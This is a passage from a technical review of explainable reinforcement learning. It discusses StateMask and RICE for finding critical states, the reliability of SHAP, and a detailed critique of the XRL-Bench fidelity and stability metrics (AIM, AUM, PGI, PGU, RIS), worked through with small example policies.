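
Their other score replaces the change in action with the change in Q-value, which can register a difference even when the action stays the same. It gave more plausible results in Blackjack, but it can pick out features that the policy ignores. In their example, an agent chooses one action a between -1 and 1 and receives the reward

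R = 100\*S2 + a\*S1

where S1 and S2 are features between -1 and 1. The best action is 1 if S1 is positive and -1 if it is negative, so S2 is irrelevant to the choice. But S2 has a Q-value score of 100, while S1's can't exceed 1. A higher S2 would make the agent much better off, whereas knowing S2 is worth nothing to it. Here a feature changes the result without changing the action. Wang and colleagues recommend the score based on actions as the default and the one based on Q-values as a supplement.

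Both scores depend on the causal diagram being right. The researchers also expect the method to struggle with images, which have too many interacting features to model.

### Finding critical moments

Most decisions in a long episode may make little difference to the return, even if they depend strongly on particular features. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding the decisions that do matter by masking the agent's actions instead of its inputs. In each state, a second network, the mask network, either leaves the agent's action unchanged or replaces it with a different, random one.

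The mask network learns to randomise actions without changing the agent's total reward. Its objective is to minimise

|expected reward of the masked agent - expected reward of the original agent|

The network could do this most easily by never interfering, so the method requires it to randomise at least a set share of the actions. Over time, it learns to randomise actions in the states where the choice matters least. The states it leaves alone are the critical ones, and the probability that it leaves a state alone is that state's importance.

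In Pong, the agent can move almost at random just after hitting the ball towards its opponent, but a random move when the ball is about to reach its own paddle may lose the point. In the road-sign example, both turns at the first junction have a return of 8, so the choice there isn't critical. The second junction is critical because the wrong turn lowers the return from 9 to -1. The method doesn't show whether the vehicle relies on the direction or the distance at that junction; a feature-importance score is needed for that.

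StateMask measures the reward by running the agent in its environment, without access to the agent's network. Cheng, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier methods were less reliable because they identified critical states from the value function, which doesn't always reflect a state's importance for the final reward. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) trains a network to predict returns from videos of episodes, then uses masks to find the critical states. These states are important for the prediction, but a different action in them would not necessarily have changed the return.

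### Using critical moments to improve an agent

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses critical moments to retrain agents that have stopped improving. It first simplifies StateMask. If a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, the masked agent can't outperform the original. Training can then maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus α each time the mask network randomises an action. Randomising an action increases this total, roughly, when the expected loss is smaller than α. The simplification cut training time by an average of 16.8%.

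The assumption is questionable for agents that need improvement. In a state where the agent makes a bad mistake, a random action may well be better than its own. The simplified mask network would then gain by randomising the action, and the state would look unimportant even though it is where the agent most needs to improve. The original objective avoids this because it penalises a rise in reward as well as a fall.

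RICE retrains the agent by starting some episodes normally and others from critical states. It finds each critical state by running the agent through an episode and picking out the most critical state. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes from critical states worked best.

The researchers compared this with restarting from randomly chosen states the agent had visited. The table shows the average reward or, for malware, the success rate in evading a detector. Higher values are better.

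| Task | Before retraining | Random restarts | Critical restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | -5.79 | -3.11 | -2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | -23.64 | -25.94 | -20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware | 42.20 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

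In the first four tasks, all with simulated robots, random restarts achieved 86% to 94% of the improvement from restarting at critical states, so finding those states added little. Finding them made a much bigger difference in the other four tasks. Random restarts achieved only about a fifth of the improvement in driving, and they made the agent worse in network defence. The malware result is less certain because the gap between the two kinds of restart is about as large as the standard deviation.

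These results are good evidence that StateMask finds moments worth practising, at least in some tasks. But the agent may have nothing to learn at a critical moment because, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues point out, it may already be taking the best action there.

They also tested the mask network more directly. They randomised the agent's actions during the part of an episode that the network rated most important, and measured the change in reward:

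fidelity = log(change in reward / largest possible change) - log(length of that part / length of the episode)

If randomising 10% of an episode causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5) - log(0.1), or about 1.6. The simplified network scored about as well as the original StateMask.

### Does importance for the action predict the loss of return?

If features that strongly influence an agent's actions also matter for its success, hiding them should lower the return more than hiding other features. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Lunar Lander with continuously adjustable engines and on five tasks in which simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible.

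Each action consists of several numbers, such as the force applied at each joint, so every feature has a separate SHAP value for each number. The researchers averaged the absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states, divided each average by the standard deviation of the corresponding number, and averaged the results to get one importance score per feature. For each feature, they then ran the agent for 100 episodes with that feature fixed at its average value.

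The table shows the correlation between a feature's importance and the return the agent still earned when that feature was masked. If importance predicts the loss of return, the correlation should be close to -1.

| Task | Features | Parts of the action | Normal return | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 | -0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | 279 | -0.829 | 69% |
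| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 | -0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 | -0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 | -0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 | -0.036 | 0.1% |

SHAP importance was a good guide to how much hiding a feature would reduce the return in the two tasks with the fewest features, and a rough guide in three others. It was useless in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop without falling, because hiding any single feature drastically reduced the return, whether its importance was high or low.

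Inaccurate SHAP values are unlikely to be the main reason for the weaker results. SHAP fills in hidden features from a set of background states, and the researchers found that five states were enough for reasonable accuracy. They used 1,000 in this test.

Recordings of the episodes suggest a better explanation for the large losses caused by hiding features of low importance. In these cases, the robot had typically fallen over or moved into a position that ended the episode early. Importance is averaged over 1,000 states, all weighted equally, so a feature that the robot needs only for a few steps to avoid falling can score low. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such failures are more likely in unstable tasks such as Hopper than in Swimmer, where the robot can't fall. They also suggest that SHAP may handle interactions between features poorly.

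The two halves of the test also differ in ways that could weaken the correlation. SHAP replaces features with values from the background states, while the second half of the test uses the average. The SHAP values also describe the agent in normal episodes, whereas an agent with a missing feature moves slightly differently from the first step. These differences can take it into states it has rarely or never visited, where its other features may no longer be enough to keep it upright.

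Low importance is also a poor guide to which features an engineer could remove together. Hiding several features at once often made the agent fail completely, even when hiding each one alone had little effect.

When the researchers hid the angle of the front segment in Swimmer, some episodes went very well and others very badly, a difference that an average return can hide. The robot has to swing its rear segment to the opposite side from its front. Without the angle, it still receives the front segment's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing. The agent therefore has to guess which side the front is on, and it comes to a standstill if it guesses wrong.

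For Hopper, the researchers also trained new agents from scratch, each without one feature. None matched the original agent's return of 3,660, but most reached about 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the agents trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the angular velocity of the foot. Most of the features the original agent needed were therefore not essential to the task.

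## How are important and unimportant features checked by masking?

Testing features by their effect on the return takes many complete episodes. Researchers who evaluate explanations often use less computation by taking states the agent has already visited, altering the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest, and recording only the policy's next output.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break metrics of this kind down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. XRL-Bench, a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, has two pairs of fidelity metrics. AIM and AUM count how often the action stays the same after masking, while PGI and PGU measure how much a little noise changes the output. All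 four average the results over k, the number of features altered.

### AIM and AUM

The idea behind AIM and AUM comes from work on text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained an explainer called L2X to find the ten words in a film review that best predicted whether a neural network would label the review positive or negative. To test its choices, they replaced all the other words with zeros, ran the network again and counted how often the label stayed the same. This measure, which they called post-hoc accuracy, was over 90%, although the reviews averaged 231 words. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time.

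Chen and colleagues wanted to know how the network would label a review given only the chosen words. They approximated this by replacing the other words with zeros, so post-hoc accuracy depends on the replacement value, just as importance scores do.

Xiong and colleagues applied the same test to actions. AUM stands for "accuracy on unimportant features masked by reference padding", and AIM is the counterpart for important features:

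AIM(k) = share of states in which the action stays the same after masking the k highest-ranked features

AUM(k) = share of states in which the action stays the same after masking the k lowest-ranked features

With n features, the simplest way to average over k is

AIM = (AIM(1) + AIM(2) + ... + AIM(n)) / n

and likewise for AUM. A good explanation should have a low AIM and a high AUM. (The paper's text describes AUM as a degree of disparity between outputs, but its tables treat higher values as better, which makes sense only if AUM measures agreement.)

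Masking the k lowest-ranked features leaves the n - k highest-ranked ones, so AUM is post-hoc accuracy averaged over different numbers of kept features. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests for classifiers, called sufficiency (keeping only the top k features) and sensitivity (omitting them).

The small policy z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2 chooses "right" in the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0). Suppose an explanation ranks the features x1, x2, x3, from most to least important. The table shows what happens when zeros replace the masked features.

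| k | Masked for AIM | Action | Masked for AUM | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | left | x3 | right |
| 2 | x1, x2 | left | x3, x2 | right |
| 3 | all | left | all | left |

The action always changes in the AIM test, so AIM is 0. It stays the same for two of the three values of k in the AUM test, so AUM is 2/3. The reverse ranking (x3, x2, x1) has an AIM of 2/3 and an AUM of 0.

AUM can't reach 1 here because the last row masks everything. That row is the same for every ranking, so it adds nothing to the comparison between explanations.

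The ranking x1, x3, x2 also gets an AIM of 0 and an AUM of 2/3, although it places the unused x3 above x2. Masking x2 or x3 alone doesn't change the action, so in this state the two metrics depend only on the position of x1. Averaging over many states would help if x2 decides the action in some of them.

Counting actions also hides changes in the agent's confidence. Shanklin and colleagues describe two graded alternatives from earlier work on text by DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output's probability when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain. If the explanation selects x1, comprehensiveness is 0.690 - 0.332 = 0.358 and sufficiency is 0.690 - 0.786 = -0.096. Lower sufficiency counts as better, so the explanation scores better than if x1 alone had reproduced the probability exactly, because removing x2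 made the agent more confident.

### Why average over k?

A test at a single k can miss differences between rankings. For example, the rankings x1, x2, x3 and x2, x1, x3 have the same top two features, so masking those features gives both rankings an AIM(2) of 0. Their average AIM scores over all k are 0 and 1/3, respectively.

Averaging over k also avoids having to justify a particular k, but it gives every k the same weight. XRL-Bench's basketball game has 520 features, and a person reading an explanation might look at only the top ten. The values of k from 1 to 10 make up only about 2% of the average, so a method could get a good AIM by ranking the middle of the list well, even if its first ten features were poorly chosen.

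### PGI and PGU

PGI and PGU, the "prediction gap" on important and unimportant features, come from benchmarks for classifiers. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, used them to compare explainers on tables of data such as credit records. They add a small amount of random noise from a bell curve to the selected features and measure the average absolute change in the predicted probability:

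PGI(k) = average of |f(x) - f(x')|, with noise on the k highest-ranked features

PGU uses the low-ranked features instead. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

In the small policy, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the probability of "right" by about 0.051 on average when added to x1, by 0.017 when added to x2 and by 0 when added to x3. The action switches to "left" only if x1 falls by more than 0.267, which happens in about 0.4% of draws. Counting action changes would therefore show almost no difference between noise on x1 and noise on x3, while PGI shows a clear one.

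The next table gives all four metrics for four rankings, averaged over k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Ranking | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.053 |

Unlike AIM and AUM, PGI and PGU separate the first two rankings. None of the four metrics checks the sign of a score. If the evaluator ranked features by absolute value, an explanation that wrongly gave x1 a large negative score, presenting it as a reason against "right", would do as well as a correct one.

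For small noise with standard deviation s, the average change is approximately

0.8 × s × √(sum of the squared gradients of the noisy features)

so the ranking with the best PGI is simply the one that sorts features by the size of their gradients. Explainers that compute gradients therefore start with an advantage. In one of the OpenXAI tests, on a credit dataset with 23 features and a logistic-regression model, plain gradients had a PGI of 0.076, against 0.039 for a random ranking. SHAP's PGI was only 0.045. That doesn't make its scores wrong, because SHAP also takes into account how far a feature's value is from its usual values, which a test with small noise doesn't measure. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make the general form of this objection: PGI and PGU may just encode a preference for particular explainers.

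The effect of noise also depends on the features' units. The Cart Pole software measures the pole's angle in radians and the cart's position in units of track. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts the angle by almost half of its 12-degree limit, but shifts the position by about 4% of the distance from the centre to the edge.

The two benchmarks also define PGU differently. XRL-Bench adds noise to the k lowest-ranked features, whereas OpenXAI holds the top k constant and adds noise to all the others. With 520 features and k = 10, XRL-Bench alters 10 features and OpenXAI alters 510. Averaging over every k removes most of the difference, because both versions then add noise to nearly all the same groups of features, in a different order. The remaining difference is that XRL-Bench includes the case where all the features are noisy, while OpenXAI includes the case where none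 are. This still matters when there are only three features. The ranking x1, x2, x3 has a PGU of 0.024 under XRL-Bench's definition and 0.006 under OpenXAI's.

A random ranking's highest-ranked features are no different on average from its lowest-ranked ones, so its PGI and PGU should be about equal if the average covers every k. In the credit test they were 0.039 and 0.098, so OpenXAI's published figures probably cover only small values of k, although the paper describes an average over all of them. Each score can still be compared with the random ranking's score on the same metric, but PGI cannot be compared with PGU.

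### What XRL-Bench tests

XRL-Bench contains six environments. Four have tabular states, which are lists of numbers, and two have screen images.

| Environment | Recorded state-action pairs | Actions | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty (basketball) | 18,889 | 52 | 520 |
| Lunar Lander | 219,392 | 4 | 8 |
| Cart Pole | 125,228 | 2 | 4 |
| Flappy Bird | 129,248 | 2 | 12 |
| Break Out | 3,776 | 4 | 21,168 |
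| Pong | 4,000 | 6 | 21,168 |

Xiong and colleagues trained the basketball agent with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, and used DQNs for the other agents. They trained each agent to a competent level (for Lunar Lander, an average score above 220 over the last 100 episodes) and then kept it fixed, so that every explainer was tested on the same policy.

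The benchmark compares seven explainers on the tabular tasks, including Integrated Gradients, SARFA, the blur method (listed as Perturbation Saliency), TabularLIME, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. TabularLIME is a version of LIME for tables, DeepSHAP passes credit backwards through the network's layers, and GradientSHAP combines ideas from Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The tabular tests are a poor match for the blur method, which was designed for screens, because blurring has no obvious meaning for a list of unlike numbers, such as a position next to an angle.

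The seventh explainer is the researchers' own TabularSHAP, which explains decision trees trained to imitate the agent's recorded actions. It uses TreeSHAP, an efficient way to compute SHAP values for trees, to measure how much each feature contributes to a tree's output.

TabularSHAP is fast on large inputs. It needed 0.003 seconds per state in Dunk City Dynasty, where GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds. NetEase has used it to trace faults in its commercial games. But TabularSHAP's scores describe the trees, not the agent's network, so it would give Agents A and B in the road-sign example identical explanations, because their ordinary journeys produce the same records.

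Since the benchmark masks the input of the original network, AIM and AUM test whether the trees' explanation also applies to the agent. The benchmark's replacement value is zero, which is a natural choice in Cart Pole, where a state of all zeros is a balanced pole on a still, centred cart. In the basketball game, some features are categories, such as a player's identity number. Zero could stand for another player, and adding a little noise to the number has no clear meaning.

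### Results for AIM and AUM

Each cell in the table gives AIM, then AUM. A random ranking would make the two equal on average, so an explainer with a higher AIM than AUM did worse than random.

| Explainer | Dunk City Dynasty | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 / 0.894 | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 0.331 / 0.566 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 |
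| GradientSHAP | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 |
| SARFA | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / 0.573 |
| Blur method | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 |
| TabularLIME | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 |

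TabularSHAP has the best score in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead over TabularLIME on AIM in Dunk City Dynasty is only 0.001, too small to be meaningful, but most of its other leads are much larger. SARFA does worse than a random ranking would on average in three of the four tasks.

In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. Xiong and colleagues write that every explainer except TabularSHAP failed there and that their AUM consistently exceeded their AIM. The claim that they failed is consistent with the table, but the metrics are reversed. All six of the other explainers have a higher AIM than AUM, which indicates failure.

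The Flappy Bird agent flaps in only about 9% of the recorded states. If the masked agent had always done nothing, it would have matched the original action about 91% of the time, whatever the ranking. Most of the scores are between 0.47 and 0.63, so zero-padding must not only have removed information but also often made the agent flap when it would otherwise have done nothing.

### Results for PGI and PGU

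The noise tests produced a different order. Each cell gives PGI followed by PGU.

| Explainer | Dunk City Dynasty | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / 1.685 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 |
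| Integrated Gradients | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 | 3.104 / 1.738 |
| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 |
| Blur method | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 |
| TabularLIME | 0.954 / 0.274 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 |

TabularLIME has the best score in four of the eight comparisons, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients have three between them, and TabularSHAP has one. The paper nevertheless lists TabularLIME among the perturbation-based methods whose "subpar performance" shows the limits of that approach.

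Many of these numbers are larger than 1, so they can't be changes in probability. For the DQN agents, they are presumably changes in the Q-value of the chosen action. The size of these changes depends on the rewards in each game, so a PGI of 6 in Lunar Lander isn't necessarily better than one of 0.65 in Cart Pole.

### Cart Pole

TabularSHAP has the best AIM and AUM of any explainer in Cart Pole. PGI should be higher than PGU, but TabularSHAP's PGI is 0.452 and its PGU is 0.522, so on average, noise on the features it ranked highest moved the output less than noise on the features it ranked lowest. TabularLIME's PGI is about twice its PGU, but its AIM and AUM are slightly worse than a random ranking's. Cart Pole has only four features, which allow just 24 rankings, so the difference between the two explainers' rankings can't be a minor detail.

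Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that noise introduces, and argue that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. That doesn't explain why DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and TabularLIME all have a PGI about twice their PGU in the same task. Those four consistently do better on the noise test, but it is unclear what the test measures.

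One likely answer is that PGI and PGU measure changes in a Q-value, while TabularSHAP learns only from actions. Suppose an agent has two features, a and b, and these Q-values:

Q(right) = 20 + 5\*b + (a - 0.2)

Q(left) = 20 + 5\*b - (a - 0.2)

The agent goes right whenever a is above 0.2, regardless of b, so an explanation of the action should rank a first. In the state a = 1, b = 1, that ranking gets a perfect AIM of 0 and the highest possible AUM, 1/2. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes Q(right) by about 0.08 when added to a and by about 0.40 when added to b. Averaged over k = 1 and 2, PGI is 0.24 and PGU is 0.40, so the correct explanation of the action fails the noise test. It fails because b moves both Q-values together. Something similar could have happened in Cart Pole, where a feature may affect the predicted time the pole stays up without affecting which way the agent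 pushes. Measuring the difference between the two Q-values instead would test this.

An AIM of 0.134 is also lower than one would expect if masking only removed information. A Cart Pole agent has to push left and right about equally often or it will run out of track, so unrelated actions from the masked and original agents would still match about half the time. The actions differed about 87% of the time, so masking usually reversed the push. The remaining features must often have favoured the opposite action, as x2 does in the small policy. A low AIM can therefore show that the masked features were outweighing others.

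The benchmark's scores can't be plain averages over k = 1 to 4. Masking all four features gives the same state for every ranking, so AIM(4) and AUM(4) must be equal. With plain averages, an AIM of 0.134 would require this shared value to be at most 0.54, while an AUM of 0.960 would require it to be at least 0.84. The paper calls its scores areas under a curve, so it may give the endpoints less weight or leave out k = 4. The weighting affects how to read the absolute scores. In the small policy, for example, leaving out k = 3 would raise the best AUM from 2/3 to 1.

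### Two attempts at each ranking

Some explainers give negative scores, so Xiong and colleagues calculated the metrics twice, ranking features once by absolute value and once by original value. They reported only the better result.

SARFA and the blur method give only positive scores in the benchmark, so ranking features by absolute value or by original value produces the same order. The other five explainers had two chances to do well, because the table reports the better result. Suppose an explainer gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of -0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Ranking by absolute value puts x1 first and gives an AIM of 0, while ranking by original value puts x1 last and gives an AIM of 2/3. The table would show 0. If the researchers chose the better ranking separately for each metric, an explainer's AIM and PGI could come from different rankings, which a user of the explanation couldn't follow at the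 same time.

The effect on the published scores is unknown. It probably can't account for TabularSHAP's lead on AIM and AUM, because DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and TabularLIME had the same advantage. But that advantage makes the comparison with SARFA and the blur method less fair. It would be better to choose one ranking rule for each explainer on one set of states and report its results on another. The tables also have no margins of error, and each environment has only one trained agent.

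### Results on images

For Break Out and Pong, the researchers tested the five explainers that can handle images. Each input has 21,168 values, so they used only every tenth k to save computation. The table again gives the pairs AIM / AUM and PGI / PGU.

| Explainer | Break Out, zeros | Break Out, noise | Pong, zeros | Pong, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 / 0.630 | 1.748 / 0.347 | 0.111 / 0.160 | 2.271 / 0.699 |
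| GradientSHAP | 0.260 / 0.655 | 1.755 / 0.384 | 0.114 / 0.153 | 2.453 / 1.164 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 / 0.652 | 1.812 / 0.364 | 0.128 / 0.169 | 2.213 / 0.770 |
| SARFA | 0.253 / 0.270 | 1.225 / 0.991 | 0.147 / 0.148 | 2.375 / 1.500 |
| Blur method | 0.258 / 0.387 | 1.370 / 0.621 | 0.148 / 0.150 | 2.346 / 1.077 |

In Breakout, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients have much higher AUM scores than SARFA and the blur method, and also do better on both noise metrics, PGI and PGU. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more faithful than perturbation-based ones. The Pong results support this less well, because SARFA and the blur method have a higher PGI there than DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients, though their PGU is mostly worse.

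The AUM scores in Pong give almost no information about the explainers. The scores range from 14.8% to 16.9%, while picking one of the six actions at random would match the agent's choice 16.7% of the time. Even with the supposedly unimportant pixels masked, the agent on average kept its original action no more often than chance. Zero-padding seems to have disrupted this policy regardless of which pixels it covered.

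### Later benchmarks

Saulières describes XRL-Bench as a benchmark dedicated to feature importance and argues that developers need such comparisons to choose a suitable method. But XRL-Bench hasn't become a common standard. A year after its release, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the lack of standardised benchmarks made results hard to compare. No later study seems to have repeated the AIM and AUM tests on a new set of agents.

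"Fidelity" also has other meanings. Cheng and colleagues use it for the change in an agent's performance after masking. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which studies several agents learning together, uses it for how similarly the agents behave when critical states are masked. Its method scored 0.92 in a multi-agent driving task, compared with 0.78 for StateMask, but these scores are not comparable with AIM or AUM scores.

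Rawal and colleagues propose AXE as a replacement for PGI and PGU in tests of classifiers. They argue that a metric should not depend on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs or share the assumptions of the explainers it evaluates. PGI and PGU do both. AXE measures how accurately the features an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output across a dataset, which doesn't require running the model on altered inputs.

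This would avoid the problem with zeros in Flappy Bird and Pong, but AXE can give a high score to an explanation that names features the policy never uses. For example, Agent A ignores the distance on a road sign, but on its usual route the distance predicts its turn perfectly because each distance appears with only one direction. An explanation that ranked distance first would therefore pass the test. This makes AXE better suited to predicting the agent's actions on familiar routes than to finding the input it relies on.

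*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores a text explanation of a policy by how accurately a language model can use it to predict what the policy will do in an unseen state. The benchmark is based on Crafter, an open-world survival game, and has three policies trained with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one collects as many items as possible, and one avoids attacking monsters. The explanations can draw on SHAP scores, which the benchmark treats as useful but possibly noisy, and on experiments that edit a state and observe the policy's new decision. A high score could partly reflect the language model's own knowledge of how people play such games, so the results need to be compared with predictions made without any explanation.

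The other proposal, *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), is to give explanations of faulty agents to a language model in place of a human programmer, then measure how well it diagnoses and repairs the faults. The proposal is still at the workshop stage and is open for feedback on whether a language model differs too much from a human programmer for the results to be useful.

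## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

XRL-Bench's fifth metric, Relative Input Stability (RIS), tests whether an explanation stays similar when the state changes slightly. For example, if a Cart Pole agent pushes right at a pole angle of 3.0 degrees and again at 3.1 degrees in the next step, an operator would expect similar explanations for the two pushes. The fidelity metrics don't test this because they compare an explanation with the policy's output in one state at a time.

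Researchers also use "stability" for several other properties. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the features an explanation selects and tests whether revealing a few more changes the network's output. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) runs an explainer repeatedly on the same input and tests whether it keeps ranking the features in the same order. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the importance scores vary across a whole dataset.

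A policy can also be stable, which usually means that it still performs well when something disturbs its observations or environment. Researchers call this property robustness, and *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for it. Robustness doesn't involve explanations, and the explanations of a robust policy can still be unstable.

### Relative Input Stability

The first stability metric for explanations, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replaced both with relative changes, so that they could compare explainers whose scores have very different ranges:

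RIS = largest value, over neighbouring states x', of ‖(e - e')/e‖ / ‖(x - x')/x‖

Here e and e' are the lists of importance scores for the original state x and its neighbour x'. The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, and the bars usually stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If the change in the input is extremely small, the formula replaces it with a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Only neighbours with the same predicted label as x count, which for an agent would mean the same action. RIS is zero or higher, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

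For example, if the policy is z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2 and the state is (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), masking each feature with zero gives scores of 0.358, -0.096 and 0. The table shows the effect of raising x1 to 0.51.

| Feature | Original score | Score in the neighbour | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.3582 | 0.3645 | 1.8% |
| x2 | -0.0959 | -0.0945 | 1.4% |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

The score of x2 changes even though x2 does not, because the logistic function flattens as z rises. Leaving x3 aside, the combined change in the explanation is √(1.78² + 1.43²) = 2.29%. The input changed by 0.01/0.5 = 2%, so the ratio for this neighbour is 1.14.

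RIS is the largest ratio over all the neighbours, so 1.14 is a lower bound that trying more neighbours could raise. Agarwal and colleagues used 50 per input, while Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, uses 200 by default. The *Average Stability* metric in Xplique, another library, takes an average instead of a maximum, so it depends less on the worst neighbour.

RIS also depends on where a feature's scale has its zero. Suppose the small policy used u = x1 + 10 as its input instead of x1, with the formula and the replacement value adjusted to match. Its actions and explanations would stay the same, but moving to the neighbour would now change the input from 10.5 to 10.51, or by 0.095%. The ratio would rise from 1.14 to 24. In Cart Pole, measuring the cart's position from the left end of the track instead of the centre would have a similar effect.

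The same-action condition needs a substitute when the explanation is for a continuous quantity, such as a value estimate. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adapts RIS to explanations of a model's uncertainty by keeping only neighbours for which the model is about as uncertain as it is for the original input. An evaluator of value maps could similarly keep only neighbouring states with about the same estimated value.

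### What the software does with zero and negative scores

The constant ε prevents division by zero only where the formula divides by the change in the input. As printed, the formula can still divide by an importance score of zero, which is the correct score for a feature the policy ignores.

Published software deals with this in different ways. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, from a medical-imaging research group at the US Food and Drug Administration, replaces every score below 0.00001 with 0.00001 before dividing. This works for x3 because its score doesn't change, and zero divided by 0.00001 is zero. But if an explainer that samples randomly gave x3 a score of 0.001 in the neighbour, x3 would have a relative change of 100 (10,000%), and the ratio would be 5,000.

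Negative scores cause a bigger problem, because the code would also replace x2's score of -0.096 with 0.00001. A change of 0.0014 would then count as a relative change of 137, and the ratio for the neighbour would be about 6,900 instead of 1.14. This would matter for SHAP scores, but it may not matter for the software's intended use, since the heat maps it was written for normally have no negative values. *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in the original RIS code, which replaces substantial negative scores with a fixed threshold.

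DIDSR's software also returns the logarithm of RIS, or zero if no neighbour keeps the original label. Because a logarithm of zero means a ratio of 1, a state so close to a decision boundary that every neighbour switches label would look quite stable. Quantus returns "not a number" by default when the prediction changes, which at least makes the problem visible.

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal and colleagues changed RIS to divide by the size of the whole list of scores, so a single zero score no longer matters. If the change in the input is measured the same way, the ratio for the small policy's neighbour is 2.16. However, the size of the input now includes features the policy never uses, which is a weakness. If x3 were 50 instead of 1, the ratio would be 88.

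### Dividing by a change inside the network or in its output

RIS treats two states as similar if their features are similar, but the network may process them quite differently. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on two circles and found neighbouring points that got the same label although their internal representations were far apart, with some closer to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does.

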